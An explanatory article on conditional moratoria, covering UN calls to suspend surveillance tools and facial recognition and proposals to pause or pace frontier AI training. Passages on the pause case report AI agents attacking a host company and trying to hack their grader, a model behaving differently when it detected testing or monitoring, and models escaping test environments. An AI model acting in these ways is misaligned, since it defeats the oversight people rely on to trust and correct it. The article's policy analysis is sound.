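# Conditional moratoria: suspending a technology until safeguards exist

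## What a conditional moratorium is

A conditional moratorium is a suspension of an activity that lasts until stated conditions are met. In Roman law, the word meant a delay in payment granted by imperial edict, and it later came to cover the suspension of almost anything. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) places a moratorium between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under new limits, or be permanently prohibited. Governments have suspended commercial whaling and nuclear tests, and biologists suspended some of their genetic experiments in the 1970s. Since 2019, United Nations officials, campaigners and researchers have called for similar suspensions in artificial intelligence. Their calls fall into two largely separate groups.

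### The two families of AI calls

The older group concerns surveillance and human rights. In June 2019 David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of surveillance technology. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in June 2020. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that put human rights at serious risk. In 2024 the European Union restricted police use of facial recognition in public places through its AI Act.

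Facial recognition software finds a face in a camera image and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that stays roughly the same across different pictures of one person. It compares this template with those on a watchlist, which are made from photographs of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold the operator has chosen. A lower threshold catches more of the wanted people but also flags more strangers. The system has to scan everyone who walks past to find the few people on the list. Lawyers call this remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by face or other bodily traits, without their taking part. It is live when it happens on the spot and retrospective when the police run it on stored footage.

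The second family concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. A model starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers feed it vast amounts of text and other data, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers after each error; later rounds reward good answers and completed tasks. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of an international pause, distinguishes three uses of a developer's computing capacity, all of which draw on the same chips: serving customers, training stronger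 models, and safety research. The pause proposals target the training of stronger models because, in Gan's description, it produces something whose properties nobody yet knows.

More recent proposals of this kind are for treaties. Gan examines one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

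The UN calls are soft law, meaning international texts, such as reports and most UN resolutions, that recommend action without creating legal obligations. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN environmental treaty, invited governments to consider holding back from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* notes that people often describe this non-binding invitation as a moratorium. According to SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for restricting sunlight reflection, no country has adopted a moratorium in response. *New governance mechanisms and international human rights law*, a student thesis, treats moratoria on the death penalty as soft-law instruments that suspend a domestic law while a country explores alternatives, with permanent change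 as the long-term aim. Someone who comes to AI from that tradition may expect a moratorium to lead towards abolition, while an engineer would expect work to resume.

### Bans, sunset dates and voluntary pauses

A ban is a prohibition with no built-in condition for ending it. People usually want a ban because they think an activity is wrong in itself or its risks are unacceptable, whereas a moratorium gives them time to learn or negotiate. In practice, a moratorium works as a ban if its lifting condition is impossible to meet, or so vague that nobody can show they have met it. SRM360 says this happened with germ-line gene therapy, which alters human DNA in ways that children inherit. A moratorium can also come to work as a ban over time. The Just Security article, which opposes a moratorium on sunlight reflection, argues that people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than their actual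 terms.

A sunset date is the date on which a measure lapses unless someone renews it, whatever the state of the safeguards. The UK Parliament glossary entry *Sunset clause* gives the usual reason for including one in a bill, which is to let Parliament judge the law on its merits again after a fixed period. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a fixed time limit for a treaty that would cap training compute. He rates it high on verifiability, since anyone can check the date, and low on accuracy, since the date doesn't show whether the risk has fallen. Developers who expected no renewal could also use the wait to prepare a larger effort for the day after.

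In a voluntary pause, the party that stops also decides when to start again. This is the ordinary meaning of "moratorium" in arms control. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of a military activity, politically but not legally binding, which the state can revoke at any time. Outsiders can seldom check whether a state is complying. A nuclear test would be obvious, but nobody can easily tell whether a country has stopped making material for warheads. Cleobury nonetheless thinks that such pauses grow stronger over time, because a government suffers more for breaking one it has kept for longer.

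A voluntary pause can also have conditions, and their wording matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the safety policies that AI developers publish, describes one developer's promise to halt development if it has not specified safeguards for its "Critical" level of capability. The developer can meet this condition by specifying safeguards, without showing that they work, and the halt applies only once a model has passed the Critical level.

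### The five parts

Herzog and Parson hold that anyone designing a moratorium must settle three basic things: its scope, the actors who adopt it and whom it binds, and the terms on which it ends. Those terms can be a length of time, an outside event, a decision procedure or some mixture. For the AI calls it helps to take this last item apart, which leaves five parts:

1. What the moratorium suspends: a sale, a use, an experiment, or training above a certain amount of compute.
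2. Whom it binds, for instance police forces, companies or states.
3. The lifting condition, which is what must be true before the moratorium ends.
4. The lifting authority, the person or body entitled to decide that the lifting condition holds.
5. What happens if nobody acts: the suspension may continue, lapse, or go back to a legislature for a vote.

Drafters have few models for the third part, the lifting condition. Finke reviewed eight sets of international agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. The treaties mostly set out how a single state may leave. This is less surprising given that most of them are meant to impose lasting restraint, but it means the drafters of an AI moratorium would have to devise a lifting condition themselves.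 Finke proposes leaving this to a new organisation, which would spend five years working out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they would choose between a two-year extension and termination.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single US government-backed AI programme, is unusually specific about the fourth part. Any staff member could trigger an initial halt, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to a civilian-led board of experts whose powers came from an act of Congress. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its setting.

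Suppose a parliament is considering two drafts of a moratorium on live facial recognition at railway stations, and the drafts differ in one line.

| Part | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it suspends | Live facial recognition at stations | The same |
| Whom it binds | The police and their contractors | The same |
| Lifting condition | A law limits use to serious crimes, and independent tests show that the system is accurate enough | The same |
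| Lifting authority | None named | The data protection commissioner, after a public hearing |
| If nobody acts | The suspension continues | The same |

Eighteen months later, the law has passed and a university reports one false alert for every 10,000 faces scanned. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that makes about ten false alerts daily. The interior minister calls this accurate enough, and a civil liberties group disagrees. The first draft gives neither of them the authority to decide. The police may switch the cameras back on because the minister approves, leaving the group to sue, or they may keep them off for years for fear of a lawsuit. Under the second draft, the minister and the group both submit evidence to the commissioner, who must rule. Everyone then knows who decides and where to contest the decision, although the commissioner may rule badly, and naming the minister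 instead would probably have led to a quicker restart.

Drafters sometimes have reason to leave vague who can end a moratorium and on what terms, because vagueness makes it easier to adopt, though also harder to end. Naming an authority can deter parties the moratorium needs. Finke observes that states may be less willing to join an agreement if an expert council could judge the risks more strictly or more loosely than they do. For geoengineering, Herzog and Parson recommend some ambiguity about the exact terms of ending a moratorium between states, so that negotiators do not commit to a form of governance before they know enough to choose one.

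### Three purposes

How a moratorium should end depends on its purpose. Herzog and Parson studied twelve historical cases, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorted them by purpose into three types.

A risk-management moratorium suspends an activity that may cause severe and poorly understood harm, when existing controls look inadequate and continuing would increase the danger or make it harder to control. The people who do the work often propose the moratorium themselves, as scientists did with recombinant DNA and with research on dangerous viruses. Some share the worry, while others hope to avoid stricter rules from outside. They need to act together, because one laboratory that stops alone changes little. The suspension gives them time to assess the risks and develop controls, and the conditions for ending it must be strict enough to convince outsiders that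 they have done so. In the virus case, outsiders found the scientists' controls so permissive that concern grew, and US funding agencies imposed a broader moratorium.

Herzog and Parson argue that a conditional moratorium must cover the risky activity without blocking the research needed to control it. This was easy with recombinant DNA, because the main danger was an escape from the laboratory, and biologists could study containment without running the suspended experiments. It is harder with geoengineering, because learning about the risks takes field experiments that differ from full deployment only in degree. Parson and a colleague therefore proposed two thresholds, a high one above which the moratorium applies and a much lower one below which research may go ahead. They left the treatment of activities between the two to be decided later.

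For AI, the rule is harder to satisfy in practice than in theory. In Gan's model, a pause stops the training of stronger AI models while safety research continues, and what researchers learn makes every later AI model less dangerous. This assumes that safety research can be fully separated from training stronger models. Some dangers may appear only in models stronger than any that exist, and studying those directly would require the training that the pause forbids. A moratorium on police use of facial recognition has a milder version of this problem, because it still allows tests with volunteers, but tests in a hall cannot fully reproduce the conditions of a crowd at dusk.

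In a principled-conflict moratorium, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. They would prefer a ban but settle for a moratorium because they lack the votes or authority to get a ban. Herzog and Parson expect that insiders will never support this type, so a government or other outside authority has to impose it. Opponents push for a broad moratorium that is hard to end, and supporters of the activity push for the reverse. No test result can satisfy both sides. If the conflict ends, it is because political alignments shift, the moratorium becomes a ban, or new technology avoids the objection, as new sources of stem cells did for part of the dispute over fetal research. That dispute is the only pure case among the twelve, so the evidence for this type is thin.

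Bargaining moratoria serve parties who understand their own interests and want a deal. The parties, which are always states in these cases, suspend acts that are tempting to each of them and could wreck the talks, such as drilling in a disputed oil field or testing another nuclear weapon. The terms must be fair enough for all of them to comply, and the suspension must last until they reach agreement. It can also put off the question indefinitely, as the moratorium on territorial claims in Antarctica has done.

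Only seven of the twelve cases clearly fit one type. The European Union, for example, stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1999 out of a mix of worries about risk, moral objections and farm interests. Opponents distrusted the expert body that kept finding the crops safe, so its findings did little to resolve the dispute.

The calls to pause AI also look mixed. A pause among researchers who want time to make models safe is risk management. A pause between the United States and China is closer to bargaining, and Gan models it that way, with both countries gaining from mutual restraint but each tempted to advance in secret. Some people who want facial recognition suspended object to its error rates and the lack of laws governing it, which engineers and legislatures could in principle fix. Others object to anyone identifying people en masse in public, which a more accurate system would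 only make worse.

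## The human-rights case for suspending high-risk uses

The human-rights argument for a moratorium starts from the rules on when a state may interfere with people's rights. Most rights allow some interference if the state can justify it. The police may search a house, for instance, if they have a warrant. UN officials have argued since 2019 that many governments using spyware, facial recognition and similar tools cannot justify this interference and should stop until they can.

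### The test for interfering with a right

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, protects privacy in article 17 and freedom of expression in article 19. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the report in which Bachelet called for a moratorium, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) explains when a state may interfere with privacy. It must meet four requirements:

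1. A law permits the interference and specifies in detail when it may happen.
2. The interference serves a legitimate aim.
3. It is necessary for that aim, and no less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. It is proportionate, meaning that the harm to people's rights is not out of scale with the benefit.

Even then, the interference must leave the essence of the right intact.

Kaye gave more detail in his own report, *Surveillance and human rights* (2019). The law must be public, precise enough for people to know how to behave, and free of clauses that give officials unlimited discretion. National security is a legitimate aim only when the interest of the whole nation is at stake, so a government cannot invoke it merely to protect itself. The state bears the burden of proof. If it restricts speech, it must prove a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a threat, and show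 that no milder restriction would protect people equally well.

To use live facial recognition cameras at the railway station in the earlier example, the police would need a law that specifies whose faces may go on the watchlist and for which crimes, since a general power to prevent crime would be too vague. Finding people suspected of serious violence would be a legitimate aim, but keeping track of opposition supporters would not. The necessity test would require the police to show that the cameras find suspects and that officers with photographs at the gates would not do about as well. Proportionality would require them to weigh the likely arrests against scanning the faces of 100,000 passengers a day, almost none of whom they are looking for.

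OHCHR adds that states must consider the cumulative effect of existing surveillance before they introduce more. The test can also rule out a measure entirely. For example, it is disproportionate to make telecommunications companies store everyone's communications data, or to make welfare recipients identify themselves by fingerprint or face without offering an alternative.

This test does not by itself lead to a moratorium. Normally a state uses its powers, someone complains, and the state then has to justify itself in court. Under a moratorium, the state has to justify the use beforehand. To defend this requirement, its supporters have to show that later complaints come too late or achieve too little. Most of the evidence for this is in Kaye's report.

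### Kaye's call on surveillance tools

Kaye wrote about targeted surveillance, mainly software that secretly gives a government access to one person's phone or computer, and left aside the bulk interception of whole populations' communications. In one of his cases, agents of the Ethiopian government allegedly infected the computer of an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland with FinSpy, a program that recorded his family's video calls and emails and logged their keystrokes. In another, journalists, politicians and UN investigators in Mexico received text messages with links that installed Pegasus, a program sold by the company NSO Group. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research organisation, found Pegasus in use against people in 45 countries.

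The targets of such surveillance could seldom get a court to act. Kaye explains that many never learn they were spied on, and others find out after the deadline for a lawsuit has passed. Courts may also refuse to hear claims against foreign governments, as happened to the man in Maryland. People had brought lawsuits or formal complaints in at least eight countries, with little success. Export controls did not solve the problem either. The main international scheme, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is non-binding, and its 42 member states designed it to protect regional and international security rather than human rights. Some companies replied that they vetted their customers, but Kaye saw no reason to believe them without public disclosure.

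He proposed a long list of reforms and acknowledged that they would take time. Meanwhile, journalists and government critics would remain exposed, so he asked for an immediate moratorium. He worded its lifting condition differently for different parties:

- Companies should stop selling and supporting the tools until they provide "convincing evidence" that their due diligence, transparency and accountability measures are sufficient to prevent or mitigate abuse.
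- Governments should stop granting export licences until there is convincing evidence of one of two things. Either the tools can be technically restricted to lawful purposes, or they will go only to countries where an independent and impartial judicial body authorises their use.
- In his closing recommendations, states should suspend the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until a safeguards regime that complies with human rights is in place.

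Judicial authorisation is the easiest of these conditions to check. An export official can read the importing country's law to see whether the police need a judge's approval, but must also find out whether the judges are independent in practice. A technical restriction is harder to imagine, because software that can read a bomber's messages can also read a reporter's. Kaye suggests features that detect misuse and switch the product off, but someone would still have to decide what counts as misuse.

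Kaye does not specify who must find the evidence convincing. For export licences, it would presumably be the exporting government, which may want the sale to go ahead. He also describes allegations that industry lobbying had weakened the European Union's export rules.

### From protests to all public places

A year later OHCHR endorsed Kaye's call on exports and added one of its own. In *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020), a report on protests, Bachelet asked states to suspend facial recognition at peaceful assemblies. The moratorium would last at least until the authorities could demonstrate that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States would also have to implement five recommendations, listed in paragraph 53(j)(i–v):

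1. Carry out human rights due diligence, the work of identifying and preventing harm to people's rights, before deploying the technology and for as long as they use it.
2. Set up effective, independent and impartial oversight, and consider requiring an independent body to authorise each use in advance.
3. Pass strict privacy and data protection laws that cover facial templates.
4. Be open about the use of recordings and facial recognition, consult the public and experts, and publish information on suppliers, purchases and accuracy.
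5. Ask private suppliers to carry out due diligence too, and to build data protection and non-discrimination into their products.

When OHCHR (2020) presented the report, a journalist asked whether the moratorium also covered places such as subways. Peggy Hicks, one of the office's directors, replied that the same standards applied to every use of facial recognition, but that the office had not officially called for a moratorium beyond protests. In September 2021, Bachelet extended the call to remote biometric recognition in all public spaces. She kept the 2020 conditions and incorporated the five recommendations by reference.

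Two of the five are awkward as conditions for lifting a moratorium. Due diligence that continues as long as a tool is in use can begin before the moratorium ends, but nobody can complete it by then. And a state that only has to "consider" prior authorisation can do so and then reject it. Kaye's legal route for spyware was stricter on this point, requiring an independent judicial body to authorise its use.

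### Three lifting conditions in one report

People who say the UN has called for a moratorium on AI are often referring to the 2021 report. It contains three such calls, each with a different scope and a different condition for lifting the moratorium.

| Paragraph of OHCHR's 2021 report | What states should suspend | When the suspension may end |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | The use of potentially high-risk technology, such as live facial recognition | When it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights" |
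| 59(c) | The sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights | When "adequate safeguards" are in place |
| 59(d) | The use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces | At the earliest, when the responsible authorities can demonstrate compliance with privacy and data protection standards and the absence of significant accuracy problems and discriminatory effects, and states have implemented the five recommendations of 2020 |

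Live facial recognition in a public place falls under all three paragraphs, so it matters which one a government follows.

Suppose a country has suspended live facial recognition at its stations. It then limits the watchlist by law to people suspected of serious crimes, gives the data protection commissioner power to inspect the system, and carries out all five recommendations. Tests find one false alert per 10,000 white passengers and three per 10,000 Black passengers. Under paragraph 59(c), the government has a reasonable case for restarting, because it has safeguards and can argue that they are adequate. Under 59(d), it probably doesn't, because the police would have to explain why a threefold difference is not a significant discriminatory effect. If engineers equalised the two rates, the police could meet 59(d) as well. They would still fail a literal reading of paragraph 45, because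 an officer could illegally add a protest organiser to the watchlist.

Read literally, paragraph 45 may be impossible to satisfy. Almost any police tool can be used to violate someone's rights, and better software would not change this, so a moratorium on these terms would work as a ban. OHCHR probably did not intend a ban, since it justifies the moratorium by saying that assessing and addressing risks can take time, which suggests that it expected the work to finish. One could read "cannot" more loosely, as requiring laws and supervision that reliably prevent violations. That reading brings paragraph 45 close to 59(c), but campaigners who want a permanent ban on the cameras can still quote the literal words.

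Paragraph 59(c) is the easiest to satisfy, because "adequate" is undefined and safeguards can be in place without anyone having measured whether they work. A government could pass a law, appoint an inspector and declare the condition met. Paragraph 59(d) is more demanding in practice, because it requires evidence of how the system performs as well as laws and oversight. It allows some error, since only "significant" accuracy problems count, and neither report specifies the tests for deciding how large an error is significant. The words "at least until" make the condition a minimum, so a state that meets it may still keep the moratorium.

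The bigger gap in 59(d) is that Bachelet names nobody to decide whether the moratorium can be lifted. The "authorities responsible", presumably the police or whichever agency wants to use the cameras, have the burden of proof, so they have to make the demonstration. In court, a party with that burden presents its case to a judge. Without an equivalent here, the police could declare their own test results good enough and restart, as they could under the draft station moratorium, which also named no lifting authority.

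OHCHR described bodies that could decide when to end the moratorium, but did not give any of them that decision. In the 2021 report it also calls for independent data privacy bodies with real enforcement powers, and for oversight of AI by some combination of courts, parliaments and regulators. In 2020 it had suggested that an independent body, preferably a judicial one, should authorise facial recognition at assemblies. A government that adopted the moratorium recommendation would have to assign the decision itself. Otherwise, the decision would probably fall to whoever had imposed the suspension.

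### Why some uses face a ban and others a moratorium

In paragraph 59(c), Bachelet asks states to ban some AI applications and suspend others. The choice depends on why a use fails the test. If a state has no proper law or has not checked the system for bias, it can fix the problem, so the use can be suspended until it does. A moratorium would be pointless for uses that no law or check could make acceptable, because they are out of proportion to any benefit or discriminate by design. OHCHR's examples of uses to ban are the social scoring of individuals by governments and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds.

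A suspended use can later be prohibited. OHCHR says that states and companies should not pursue a use further if due diligence shows no meaningful way to mitigate the harm. A moratorium in this scheme is a period for finding out whether a use can ever comply.

OHCHR says that software that is supposed to read people's emotions from their faces lacks a solid scientific basis. It concludes that the use of this software by public authorities "risks undermining human rights", but does not list it among the uses to ban. The weak scientific basis might seem to justify a ban, because a measure that doesn't work cannot be necessary.

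Live facial recognition is the most contested case. Bachelet called for a moratorium on it, which implies that some uses could eventually pass the test, but the same report welcomed recent efforts to "limit or ban" it. Her position on protests was similarly mixed. In 2020 OHCHR told states never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants, but it also recommended a moratorium on using it at peaceful assemblies. These recommendations are consistent if the moratorium covers only uses that the prohibition does not, such as identifying someone in the crowd whom the police suspect of a serious crime. OHCHR also noted doubts about whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate. People who think it never could be, at protests or in any other public place, want a permanent ban.

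A government can object that the test works case by case, while a moratorium stops a whole category of uses. Tracking protesters would fail the test, but a two-hour search for a kidnapped child at one station might pass if a law allowed it. A moratorium on live facial recognition in public places would stop both. The best reply is that without legal safeguards, nobody outside the police can make sure that cameras installed for the search have been switched off before next week's demonstration. This reply is persuasive for countries with no specific law and little oversight, as OHCHR described in several countries in 2020. It is weaker where an independent body already enforces a detailed law, but in such a country paragraph 59(c) might already allow the moratorium to end.

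### What the High Commissioner has asked for since

Volker Türk, who succeeded Bachelet in 2022, has relied more on due diligence and, recently, on limits for the most powerful systems. In July 2025, he told a meeting in Geneva that human rights should be the blueprint for governing new technology (UN News, 2025). In a February 2026 interview, he compared AI to medicines, which may need long testing before companies can sell them (UN News, 2026). The comparison puts the burden of proof on the maker, as a moratorium would. But he asked only that companies carry out human rights impact assessments when they design, launch and market AI tools, whereas a drug company also needs a regulator's approval.

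His office published another report in June 2026 on what human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary of the report by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, again identifies due diligence as the report's central concept.

Türk's language became more urgent that September, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments. Speaking to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, he called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI (WAM, *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and "agreed red lines" (Prothom Alo, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*) among the countries that host AI companies and their suppliers, though a red line is closer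 to a ban than to a moratorium.

A week later Türk published an open letter whose main request looks more like a moratorium. He asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, as a precaution, until research to make it safe was complete. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, which can then do the same. He also asked governments to require independent verification of what AI agents can do, and proposed an independent body empowered to investigate serious incidents. He called companies' own efforts an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient". The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* describes the letter in detail.

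The word "moratorium" does not appear in the Tribune's account and seems to have largely dropped out of the High Commissioner's recent public statements on AI. Türk's request about self-improvement keeps the idea of restricting an activity until a condition holds, but he asked for a limit, which may allow some of the activity to continue. He also applied it to how companies develop AI, while Bachelet's moratoria had applied to the sale and use of finished systems.

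The condition for lifting restrictions has changed as well. For biometric recognition, Bachelet wanted laws and oversight along with evidence about accuracy and bias. For self-improvement, Türk wants research to show how to make it safe, which is closer to what advocates of a pause in frontier training ask for. Like many such conditions, this one is vague. Researchers rarely agree that a subject is complete, and in the reported version of the letter Türk does not name anyone to decide when research on self-improvement is. The independent verifiers he proposes could decide, but he asks them to check what AI agents can do, without linking their findings to the end of the limit.

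## The case for pausing frontier AI training

A police force with facial recognition cameras knows roughly what the cameras do, and the human-rights dispute is about whether it may use them. The developer of a frontier model often can't say what the model will be able to do, or how it will behave, until training is over. People who want to pause training argue in four steps:

1. Developers are making models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them.
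2. Some of the harm an uncontrolled model could do would be permanent, so nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
3. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
4. Developers therefore have to stop together, by agreement or by law, until control has caught up.

### The steps of the argument

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for thinking that control of AI is falling behind its progress. First, progress has sped up sharply since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little damage, but he fears that within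 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Testing is also getting harder. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of Astra, an OpenAI model that is very good at hacking. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. The testers also read Astra's written reasoning, but the model wrote much less of it when they told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra after the testers reported that they could not tell whether it was safe.

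Suppose developers release a stronger model every four months. Researchers study the models in order and need six months to learn how to control each one. After two years there are six new models, and researchers can control four. A six-month pause lets them catch up by one model, and a one-year pause closes the gap. If training then resumes at the old speed, the gap grows again by one model a year. A pause has a lasting benefit only if researchers use it to find methods that also work on later models, or if development resumes more slowly.

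Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for a related reason. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But the same objection could apply again if the next models are dangerous in ways that current ones are not.

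The claim about permanent harm depends on events that nobody has seen. In his introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the economist Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. Nobody can recall a spreading virus the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car, so if that is a real possibility, waiting for the first disaster before regulating is a bad plan. How much delay the risk justifies depends on how likely the disaster is, and people who have studied the question disagree widely. Fist and Khan therefore recommend starting now to prepare the means to slow down, and choosing measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

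Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists who restrained themselves in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on their own in 2026, but only for limited periods, and OpenAI complained of the cost.

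If all this is right, developers need some common restraint, but not necessarily a pause. It could also be a limit on the pace of development or a set of rules for each new model. People who accept the first three steps disagree mostly about which restraint to choose.

### What the public texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other researchers and executives signed it, but no pause followed.

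In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence about systems that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The signatories called for a "prohibition", but they also said what should end it, which makes it a conditional moratorium.

The third text is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed in July 2026 by more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies and quoted by Fist and Khan. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

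The most detailed text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' summary.

| Part | March 2023 letter | October 2025 Statement | July 2026 staff letter | September 2026 bill (the pause) |
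|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it suspends | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing yet | Development of advanced AI |
| Whom it binds | All AI labs | Nobody specified | Nobody | Any person or organisation under US law |
| Lifting condition | None beyond the period, "at least 6 months" | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" | None | A federal body is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes" |
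| Lifting authority | None named | None named | None | In effect, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| If nobody acts | Training may resume after six months | The prohibition continues | Development continues | The pause continues |

The 2023 letter called for a minimum pause and a programme of work, but it did not make the end of the pause depend on completing the work. If the experts had still been arguing over the protocols in September 2023, a lab could have resumed training and said it had done what the signatories asked. The signatories also did not say how to measure a system's power.

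The 2025 Statement would lift its prohibition on superintelligence only after broad scientific consensus and public buy-in, but it is hard to tell when either has been achieved. A consensus might count as broad with a tenth of scientists dissenting, or perhaps a quarter. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Since no one has the authority to choose between these definitions, an opponent of superintelligence could always deny that the conditions had been met, and the prohibition could last indefinitely.

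*Pacing the Frontier* avoids these problems by asking for less. Its signatories want governments to be able to slow automated AI research, but take no position on whether governments ever should. This helps explain why so many employees, and two of their employers, could support it.

Sanders and Casar's pause has the clearest end condition, because anyone can see whether a department exists and has published rules. The pause could end before anyone has shown that the models are safe, though. Safety would be assessed at the next stage, when developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

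*What's in a Pause?*, a 2023 contribution to an online debate among supporters and critics, argues that technology would quickly outrun any fixed policy, so a broad moratorium needs a body that can make and enforce decisions. It proposes that every country pass a law at once, to take effect in 2025, banning the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator has reviewed it. The regulator's experts would relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as they came to agree that it was safe.

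Sanders has also tried to restrict the hardware. According to Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, he was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building AI data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to halt new ones. Inspectors would find this easier to enforce than a limit on training, because such large building sites are hard to hide. However, it is an imprecise way to pause frontier development, because companies could keep training stronger models in existing data centres. When computing capacity ran short, they might cut safety research before they cut training. The idea also appeals to people with little interest in superintelligence, such as residents who don't want a data centre nearby.

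### What the developers propose

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, they wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, with governments and developers deciding together when to do so. Developers would probably have to check on one another, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Clark and Favaro did not propose starting a pause, and they left its conditions to later talks.

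Amodei went further on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and wrote that this "does not mean halting model training". His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check what it does during training as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
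- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step raises a problem under competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies could begin without an antitrust waiver or new legislation, and would need the government's help mainly with other countries. Altman also conceded that the industry's existing safety policies dealt with the release of finished models and neglected their development.

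On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary standards to law and set out five principles for legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also report serious incidents publicly.
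2. A government agency, or independent testers whom it licenses, must test and audit the models. The regulator can block a model that is too dangerous.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators, as banks admit supervisors.
4. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The agency can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
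5. A company may not train or deploy models above a given level of capability without matching safety measures. The agency sets the levels.

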